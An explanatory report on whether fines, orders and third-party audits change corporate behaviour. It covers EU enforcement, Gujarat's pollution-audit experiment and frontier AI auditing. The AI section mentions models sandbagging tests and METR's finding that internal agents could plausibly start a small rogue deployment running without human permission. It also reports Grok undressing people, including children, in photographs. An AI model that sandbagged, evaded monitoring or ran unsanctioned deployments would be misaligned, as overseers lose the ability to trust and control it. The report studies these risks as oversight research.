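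Both studies cover years before Europe's largest privacy fines, so they measure the effect of the law and the threat of penalties. Research on cookie banners comes closer to testing the effect of actual fines. At the end of 2021 France's regulator, the CNIL, fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because their sites made it harder to refuse cookies than to accept them. The CNIL could act without Ireland's regulator because it used a separate law on cookies. It also ordered both companies to fix the problem within three months or pay €100,000 for each day of delay. Google then redesigned its banner across the EU.

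*A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) used archived copies of 11,364 websites to examine how other sites responded. In France, 16% more sites had a reject button by March 2022, and a further 22% added one by September. No similar jump occurred when the CNIL published its recommendations in 2020, or when its grace period for following them ended in 2021. This is good evidence that penalties on famous companies can change the behaviour of others, much as fines on one polluter made neighbouring plants more careful. However, a CNIL employee co-wrote the study, and other events in 2022, including a wave of complaints from noyb, may also have contributed to the change.

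The pattern across countries is less clear. The number of reject buttons was moderately correlated with how many cases a country's regulator had brought (0.42) and more strongly with whether it had published guidance (0.62), but countries that care more about privacy may have more of all three. Overall compliance also remained low. Among sites that had shown a banner throughout, the share with a reject button rose from 3% in 2018 to 31% in 2024, six years after the law took effect.

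### OpenAI in Italy

The same contrast between fines and orders appears in Europe's first major privacy case against an AI developer. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. Within weeks the company published a privacy notice, let people keep their data out of training, and added age checks. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the ban with these changes.

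In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for failing to report the fault, training on personal data without a legal basis and other breaches. It also ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. A court in Rome suspended both measures in March 2025 and annulled them a year later.

The court never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary four days after the fault, and in February 2024 the Irish regulator recognised it as OpenAI's European base. The court held that from then on only the Irish regulator could decide the case. Other European regulators with open investigations had already sent their files to Dublin. By March 2026, no other regulator in Europe had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch.

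Ireland's regulator has changed how companies develop AI without fining them. In June 2024, after discussions with the regulator, Meta paused its plan to train AI models on Europeans' public posts. It resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, an easier way to object and technical safeguards. In August 2024 the regulator asked Ireland's High Court for an urgent order to stop X from using European users' posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended within weeks.

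### Google, Apple and the threat of daily penalties

In competition law, the European Commission decides cases itself and can combine a fine with an order. It began investigating Google in 2010, and in 2017 it found that Google had illegally placed its own price-comparison service above its rivals' in search results. It fined Google €2.42 billion and gave it 90 days to treat rivals equally. After that, Google's parent company, Alphabet, would owe up to 5% of its average daily revenue for each day of delay. Based on Alphabet's 2016 revenue, the maximum was about $12 million a day, which would match the original fine in roughly seven months.

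The order quickly changed Google's shopping box but did not settle the broader dispute over whether Google favours its own services. Google met the deadline by running its shopping service as a separate business and letting rivals bid against it for places in the box. The EU's top court confirmed the fine in September 2024, seven years after the Commission imposed it. Throughout that time, rivals complained that they had to pay for the visibility they had lost. In March 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view, this time under the Digital Markets Act, that Google still favoured its own services in search.

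In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million under the Digital Markets Act for preventing app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. The fine equals about half a day of Apple's revenue, which would be a small price for keeping control of a business that earns billions. But the Commission also gave Apple 60 days to change its terms. If Apple failed to comply, the Act allowed daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover, which would add up to another €500 million about every 11 days.

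Apple announced new terms on the last day, and arguments over its fees continued for another year. *Apple's long-running app store battle with the EU* (Lovejoy, 2026) reports that the Commission welcomed a further revision in August 2026, with commissions of 5% to 26%. A month earlier, the General Court had rejected Apple's appeals against its gatekeeper status, according to Telecompaper's *EU court dismisses Apple appeals against 'gatekeeper' status*. In a separate case, Apple made it easier for iPhone users to choose another browser, and the Commission closed its investigation without a fine.

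### X and Grok

The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission imposed the first fine under the Act on X in December 2025, after a two-year investigation. It objected to X's blue checkmarks because anyone could buy one, which could mislead users about who was genuine. It also objected to poor access to advertising data and poor data access for researchers.

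Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's proposals for ending these breaches in July 2026. X is still trying to have the 2025 decision annulled. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X's case. Like Amazon, X has agreed to change its conduct while fighting the fine.

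The fine did not make X more careful about its other duties under the same law. Around the time the Commission imposed it, X users discovered that Grok would digitally undress people, including children, in photographs on request. The Commission opened an investigation in January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), and Ireland's privacy regulator opened another in February.

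Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. By then X had submitted three yearly risk reports under the Act. None of them assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child abuse material on X as a low risk. The December 2025 fine was only a few weeks old, too recent to have changed X's whole approach to risk, but two years under investigation hadn't prompted X to assess Grok either. At the start of December 2026, eleven months after opening its investigation into Grok, the Commission had not reached a decision.

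### What do fines add to orders?

People who defend large fines can accept most of this record and still argue that a fine sets a precedent. When a regulator privately persuades a company to change, other companies learn little about what the law requires. The Cross-Border Data Forum makes this point about AI, where European regulators have issued plenty of guidance but almost no final decisions.

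The French cookie cases support the argument, as does *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025), which found that most websites comply quickly once a ruling condemns a particular design. But it also found cookie paywalls, which make visitors either accept tracking or pay, on 6.3% of EU sites, compared with 0.7% in the first study of the practice. A ruling against one design can push companies towards another, as it did with Meta.

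Whether a case sets a precedent also depends more on the court's reasoning than on the size of the fine. The Amazon judgment clarified the law on targeted advertising even though it cancelled the €746 million fine, and the General Court's judgment against Meta concerned a ban with no fine. The case over Italy's fine on OpenAI set no precedent on AI and privacy, because the court decided only who had the right to hear it.

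The better argument for fines is that companies can ignore orders if there is no penalty for doing so. For example, when the Garante lifted its ban in April 2023, it told OpenAI to run an information campaign by mid-May. OpenAI made the changes it needed to return to the Italian market but, according to the Garante, never properly ran the campaign. The fine, which was partly for this failure, no longer exists.

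The effects of fines and orders can't be fully separated in these cases, since regulators often impose both in the same decision. A company may also obey an order because an earlier fine convinced it that the regulator was serious. Still, the penalties that seem to have worked best were those that companies could avoid by changing their behavior. A fixed fine for past conduct costs the same whether or not the company stops, so it gives the company a financial reason to stop only if it expects another fine. A daily penalty increases with each day the breach continues, and a ban takes away the revenue from the breach. The EU's AI Act allows such a ban, whereas California's SB 53 relies on fines for past violations.

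## Do audits in other industries find what companies would rather hide?

A regulator can't punish a breach or order a company to stop it until someone finds it. Laws often leave this to a third-party auditor, whom the audited company usually chooses and pays. Facebook's assessor approved its privacy controls during the years of the Cambridge Analytica leak, and outsiders still can't tell why. Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat could answer this kind of question about factory audits because they measured the pollution and compared it with the auditors' reports.

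### An experiment with polluting factories

Gujarat has required yearly environmental audits of its more polluting plants since 1996, when the state's High Court created the scheme to make up for weak government inspections. Each plant hired an audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent its report to the plant and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

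The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed new certification every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report. A plant that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

Hardly anyone trusted the audit results. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, and many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator did little with the reports because it thought they were inaccurate, and industry went to court to abolish the scheme on the grounds that the regulator did nothing with them.

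The researchers and the regulator tested a different system at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of a negotiated fee from the plant. This covered the cost of measuring and left a modest profit.
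3. Engineering colleges re-checked a random fifth of the readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

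Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants that were audited under the old rules. The auditors did not expect this, and the difference between their readings and the colleges' readings shows how much the auditors misreported.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
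| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The invented numbers clustered just below the legal limit, which was 150 milligrams per cubic metre for particles in chimney gas. Under the old rules, auditors put 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The re-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. Auditors probably chose figures just inside the limit because these looked less suspicious than very good ones. The new rules did not end the practice completely. Auditors still put 39% of plants in this range, while the re-checks found 14%.

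Plants polluted less once their auditors became more honest. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network whose members ran the study, reports a 28% reduction. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

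The average effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They think those readings were genuine, because the plants had long records of violations.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly the worst polluters, and many of them remained over the limit. An accurate audit gave a plant a reason to change only if the regulator was likely to act on it, and the regulator was much more likely to act on extreme violations. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases.

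### What made the auditors more honest?

Because plants were randomly assigned to the new rules, the rules as a whole must have caused the improvement. The experiment can't show which part mattered most, because every plant in the new scheme got all of them together. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. If nobody re-checked the readings, an auditor could take a higher fee without reporting more accurately. Re-checks would do less if plants could still choose their auditors, since a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. And an auditor whose fee didn't cover the laboratory tests would have reason to skip them, whether or not the plant had chosen the auditor.

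Nine audit firms in the study's first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. So the improvement did not come from more honest firms joining the scheme, or from the extra income making firms better at their work everywhere.

The evidence for two of the individual parts is weaker. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began, which suggests the bonus mattered. But the bonus began for all the auditors in the scheme at once, so another change at that time could have caused the jump. Auditors working under the old rules also became more accurate after a surprise re-check, though Duflo and colleagues treat this finding as tentative.

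The researchers estimated that the scheme cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth about $7,300, though the benefit estimate relies on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution. They also warned that the results might fade over time, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors they were checking.

### Why did twice as many inspections achieve so little?

A regulator that lacks information could send out more of its own inspectors instead of repairing the audits. The same researchers tested this in Gujarat at the same time by doubling the inspection rate for a random group of plants and assigning the extra visits at random (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). Compliance rose only slightly.

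Most of the plants had the required equipment, and it worked well when they ran it, so they could have chosen to pollute less. *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, the researchers' plain-language account in Microeconomic Insights, reports that the extra visits mainly led plants just above the pollution limit to cut their emissions to just below it.

The extra inspections mostly went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose where to send inspectors, it visited half of the plants less than once a year and the suspected worst polluters up to ten times. The extra visits, which were assigned at random, found many more plants slightly over the limit but no more at five or ten times the limit, and the regulator seldom punished other plants severely. In Becker's formula, the extra inspections raised the chance of detection (p) for plants whose expected fine (F) was close to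 zero. The study's model suggests that inspections cut pollution three times as much when the regulator chose the targets as when it spread the same number at random.

Better audits got the worst polluters to cut emissions while more inspections did not, probably because audits produce better information. An inspector's spot check lasts about half an hour, and a plant can run its pollution controls for that long. An honest auditor spends about a day at the plant in each of three seasons and leaves a written record of its emissions. Neither experiment compared the two directly, but the researchers suggest stronger audits as one way to improve the regulator's information.

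### Where other audits broke down

Many of Gujarat's auditors did not take proper measurements, whereas Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, found problems but failed to report them. Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, about half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. In February 2001 its partners discussed Enron's aggressive accounting and decided to keep the client, noting that the fees might reach $100 million a year. Soon afterwards Enron complained about Carl Bass, an Andersen specialist who had objected to some of the accounting, and Andersen took him off Enron's business.

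Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that Andersen's clients were no more prone to fraud than other companies. The problem was therefore probably the arrangement between auditor and client, and another firm with the same client would have faced the same temptation.

The credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that sold bundles of mortgages paid the agencies to grade them. The weakness was that a bank could seek opinions from several agencies and hire the most generous. According to the official American inquiry into the crisis, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were later downgraded.

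Some of those grades resulted from honest mistakes about house prices, but two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that money also influenced the ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that within a single agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with customers. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency charged the companies and the other charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business to lose. In 2008 New York's attorney general persuaded the agencies to charge for their work up front. This gave them less to lose by giving an unwelcome opinion, although the banks still chose which agency to hire.

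Factory certification failed at an earlier stage, the inspection itself. In August 2012 the Italian firm RINA certified the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions that covers fire safety. The certificate was meant for the factory's foreign customers, and RINA had relied on a local company for the inspection. About three weeks later a fire killed more than 250 workers, many of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire as part of an extortion attempt. No inspector could have predicted that, but an inspector could have found out whether people were able to leave the building, which the workers surely knew.

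At Boeing, the employees who checked the aircraft knew it well, but vital information did not reach the regulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing gave more power to MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input, and important FAA officials did not learn of the change. Faulty sensor data triggered MCAS in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents who did certification work for the FAA had reported potential undue pressure.

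Aviation is nevertheless one of the industries where the state does the most checking. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine American audit regimes and found public bodies heavily involved in designing aviation audits, collecting the evidence and judging it. The study did not measure how well the audits worked. The Boeing case suggests that a regulator can take part in every stage and still depend on evidence from people whose employer wants the approval.

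### A car that recognised the test

An audit can also fail when the auditor is honest, competent and independent. From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the standard pattern of speeds and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves in a laboratory. During a test, the software ran the pollution controls fully, so the laboratory's accurate readings didn't reflect normal driving. On the road it cut the controls back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

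Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by putting portable instruments in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads, a test that the software did not recognise. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year after the researchers published their results in 2014. It confessed in September 2015 because American regulators could keep its cars off the market and refused to approve the next year's diesel models without an explanation.

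Companies can use the same trick without software. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance under both the old and the new rules, so a plant could switch on its pollution controls for the day. The colleges' re-checks were a better test partly because they were unannounced.

### Has anyone repaired a failing audit system?

Gujarat adopted much of the experiment's design. 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, reports that the regulator changed its rules in January 2015 to assign auditors at random, set their fee in advance and have academic auditors re-check their work. Plants pay the fee. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither plants nor officials can influence the choice. Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025) reports that India's government has since issued national rules that also assign auditors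 at random. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, on the legal blog Law and Other Things, warns that unclear lines of authority and a lack of transparency could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

The United States took a different approach after Enron, still letting companies pay their auditors but inspecting the auditors' work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which can investigate audit firms, fine them and bar them from auditing public companies. It inspects firms with at least 100 public-company clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. The law also restricted the other services firms could sell to the companies they audited.

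Three former heads of the SEC wanted Congress to go further and make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress declined. Gujarat's experience suggests that rotation alone would not have achieved much. Its old rules already required plants to change auditors after three years, but they could pick another lenient firm.

The inspections seem to have improved audits. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors the board could inspect with auditors it could not. Some foreign governments barred the board from inspecting their auditors, even those whose clients sold shares in the United States. Auditors the board could inspect more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulation. Countries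 that keep inspectors out may differ in other ways, so the comparison is weaker than Gujarat's random draw.

*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) uses the fact that the inspection regime reached different companies at different times. Once the regime covered a company's auditor, the company's share price reacted more strongly to surprises in its reported profits, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. This is only indirect evidence that the figures had become more accurate.

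### The accounting board in 2026

The board has survived an attempt to abolish it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have ended its funding and moved its work to the SEC. A Senate official then ruled that the provision did not belong in that kind of bill, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can’t remain in budget bill, Senate official rules*. The SEC has since appointed a new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, and new board members. A law firm expects gentler inspections and fewer enforcement cases, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*.

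The board is also getting smaller. Its 2025 budget was almost $400 million (Thomson Reuters, *Former regulators, academics say provision to eliminate PCAOB violates Byrd Rule*, 2025). It has approved a budget of $350 million for 2027, which the SEC must still confirm (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026). In August 2026 it announced plans to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026).

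A more important change may be in what the inspectors examine. Bramwell, in *PCAOB Establishes Inspections Modernization Council*, cites a Financial Times report that the board is considering inspecting fewer individual audits and doing more to grade each firm's overall quality control system. Logothetis has described the plan differently. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026), he wants inspectors to use the firms' own assessments to find risky audits, and thinks they might end up inspecting more of them.

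Using the firms' assessments to choose targets could work well, since Gujarat's regulator did better when it targeted its inspections. Grading the firms' quality control systems instead of their audits would be riskier. An audit firm can have an excellent manual and still approve false accounts, and an inspector finds this out by reading the files of a particular audit. The board has also proposed dropping a 2024 requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. If both changes went ahead, inspectors would rely more on the firms' own systems while fewer outsiders tested them.

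### Which features make an audit detect problems?

The best-supported audit feature is an independent re-check of the auditor's work. Gujarat's reforms included one, the American evidence also comes from inspecting auditors, and the road tests that caught Volkswagen were in effect a re-check of the official results. Re-checks work best when the checkers repeat the measurement itself and nobody knows in advance which results they will check.

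Taking the choice of auditor away from the company probably matters too, although the experiment can't separate its effect from the others. Softer rules leave much of the conflict of interest in place. Illinois's AI law, for example, forbids fees that depend on the audit's result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to please the client.

It is less clear that the money must come from outside the audited company. A fixed fee that the company cannot withhold may work as well as a central fund, if it covers the real cost of the work. Gujarat now relies on such a fee, but the experiment used outside money, so it did not test this arrangement.

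Random assignment also has a drawback in complicated industries. A new auditor can measure chimney gas on the first day, but may need months to understand a bank's accounts. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. This gives auditors time to learn, but they may also grow close to the people they audit.

None of this helps if the auditor sees only what the company has prepared, or if nobody acts on the report. The cleaner water in Gujarat depended on a regulator willing to cut off a factory's electricity. That regulator hardly reacted to smaller violations, and accurate audits did little to reduce them.

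Audit results are a poor guide to whether the audit system works. The PCAOB's August 2026 inspection reports on the six largest American audit firms showed better results (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*). The firms may have improved, or the inspectors may have become more lenient, as *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) suggests. Gujarat's regulator had the same difficulty. Auditors there passed 85% of readings, and only a second set of measurements showed that the true figure was 56%.

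## What can an auditor of an AI company see and test?

An auditor in Gujarat could put a probe in a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. An AI auditor has three things to examine, and none is as simple. The first is how a model behaves, such as whether it will help a user plan a cyberattack. The second is how the company works, including who can copy the model's weights, who approves a release, and what happens when a safety test goes badly. The third is whether the company's public claims are true, such as a claim that outside biologists tested a model for two weeks.

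A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. A model may refuse every dangerous request in a test while thieves copy it from a poorly secured server. A company can also be honest about its safeguards even if they are weak.

### What does each kind of access reveal?

Many outside evaluators can only send a model questions and read its answers, which specialists call black-box access. One successful test is enough to prove that a model can do something dangerous, but failed tests can't rule this out, because a more skilful question might have worked. Companies also put filters around their products, so an auditor who tests only the public version doesn't learn what the model could do if someone got past the filters.

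An auditor with access to the model's internals can also switch off the filters, examine the numbers the model computes as it works, or train it a little more to bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. This access helps the auditor investigate whether the model is deliberately doing badly on tests, and check that the tested model is the one customers use.

None of this shows how the company makes decisions. In the earlier example, managers cut a promised two-week biology test to three days. An auditor wouldn't discover that by questioning the model, but would by reading the test logs or talking to the biologists. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors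 primarily need access to people.

Even with documents and interviews, the auditor depends on what the company chooses to mention. To rule out a secret model, the auditor needs a reliable record of how the company used its computers. If its chips ran for a million hours and the projects it declared account for only 700,000, the auditor can ask about the other 300,000. An accurate record is technically difficult to keep, and most audits would have to rely on the company's own account of its computer use.

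### The "Frontier AI Auditing" proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a system that would cover all three objects of audit. Miles Brundage, the lead author, belongs to AVERI, a think tank set up to promote such audits, and several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models.

Under the proposal, auditors would judge the company as a whole, because an accurate finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might approve the main chatbot while the company's own engineers use a stronger, unreleased model with fewer safeguards. The company might also loosen a filter a week after the audit, so the proposal calls for findings to expire when the facts behind them change, and for automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

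It defines four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), which state how much a reader can rely on an audit:

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on and off; some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
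| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals; logs, decision records and past incidents; interviews across departments | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, all relevant staff and continuous records of computer use | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
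| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost figures very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible.

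An AAL-1 auditor would probably accept the "two weeks" stated in the company's summary of the shortened biology test. An AAL-2 auditor might discover the truth by reading the logs, if the sample included this test and nobody had altered the logs. An auditor would expect to catch most concealment only at AAL-3. So the levels that the proposal recommends for now are better at catching carelessness than lies. That is still useful, since a company may break its own rules through haste or confusion, but an AAL-1 report gives little reassurance to someone who distrusts the company.

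Companies have more reason to worry about delay and the exposure of their secrets than about the cost of an audit, which is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Even a $1 million audit is cheap compared with the $200 million that an early release was worth in the example.

#### Access and secrecy

The proposal would protect AI companies' secrets with rules like those used in company mergers, where a small team may read a rival's confidential papers under strict conditions. AI auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored laptops, with only some of the team seeing the most sensitive material. Illinois's law already allows developers to impose such restrictions.

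Auditors should also keep their tests secret from the company. It must not watch the tests or train its models on the questions, since it could then prepare for the next audit. Auditors can hide distinctive strings of text among their questions, and a model that later reproduces those strings was probably trained on the test.

If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what it withholds, as financial auditors sometimes do. The company may correct factual errors in a draft, but the auditor should record the company's objections so that readers can see what changed.

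#### Independence

Under the proposal, a lead auditor may not own shares in the company or sell it consulting services. Staff of either must wait before joining the other. The auditor's fees may not depend on the audit's result.

Brundage and colleagues accept that this isn't enough if the company can still choose its auditor, and they wanted progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. They also want a body like the American accounting board to inspect the auditors.

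Some of these rules are hard to apply in such a small industry. In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A firm that audits only frontier developers could hardly stay below that threshold, because it has so few possible clients. Many of the best-qualified people also hold shares in the companies, so the proposal would let them help with an audit if they disclose their holdings, but not lead it.

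#### Should the state do the auditing?

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors under public supervision, because governments struggle to hire specialists and keep up with the technology. Stein and colleagues think private firms can handle security and management audits, which are common in other industries, and tests that only query a model. But they want public bodies directly involved in safety-critical tests that use a model's internals, where the information is most sensitive and mistakes could hurt the most people. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this.

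Both plans need a government that understands AI well enough to judge an auditor's work. The EU's AI Office already has the legal power to commission evaluations. The plans differ mostly on whether officials should run the hardest tests themselves.

### What pilots have followed?

Most of the public record comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports check whether the company's claims are true. Brundage and colleagues count the first review, from October 2025, among the earliest AAL-1 audits (METR employees were among the paper's co-authors).

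In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of AI automating AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR published that review together with an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

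For this second review, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. That is enough to test an argument closely, but much less than the logs and interviews an auditor would need to check that the company's account is true.

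METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a broader pilot that assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning, along with confidential information about how it used and monitored the models. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but couldn't have made it hard to shut down.

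The companies could not veto the report, though some had been able to veto METR's earlier evaluations. But any company could withdraw without METR telling the public, until it approved its confidential information for release. Companies could also remove or anonymise that information, and METR announced a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions.

METR acknowledges that its dependence on good relations with the companies affected its judgment. It sometimes left out unflattering statements that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR takes no payment for these assessments but accepts free use of the models, according to *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. So removing the fee doesn't make an auditor independent if the company can still refuse it future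 access.

METR ran a second exercise from August to October 2026 and published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report that autumn. AVERI also plans audit pilots, though Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the organization does not aim to become the auditor itself.

More audits may follow soon. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, reports Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledge is voluntary, with no date by which the auditors must finish. It builds on an accord from September, which calls for independent assessment but doesn't define who may do it or what independence requires, as Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out. One developer could hire a demanding auditor and another could hire the firm that designed its controls,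 and both would keep the promise. (Desai's own company sells AI audits, so it would benefit from stricter qualifications.)

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have much the same access as its own risk teams and the right to publish. The company could remove secrets from their reports, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo objects that evaluators with a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks will come to see the staff as friends. This is a real drawback, but the same closeness would let an evaluator hear that a test had been shortened.

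### New York City's audits of hiring software

The law has required audits of simpler algorithms for several years. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for racial and gender bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

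The main measure is an impact ratio. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. American officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum. An employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool, unless another law forbids it.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices from 13.

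The study can't show that 95% of employers broke the law, because the law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its software does. An employer with no audit on its website might be breaking the law, might use no such software, or might have decided that its managers rely on the software too little for the law to apply. An outsider can't tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

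The published audits are hard to interpret for the same reason. Nearly all of them reported ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may be fair, but an employer that got a bad result could also stop using the tool, or decide that the law didn't cover it, and publish nothing.

The city could have found out more by asking employers for records, but a New York State Comptroller's review of enforcement, published in December 2025, found that the city had done little. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and received only two in two years. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, and three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached the right office. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

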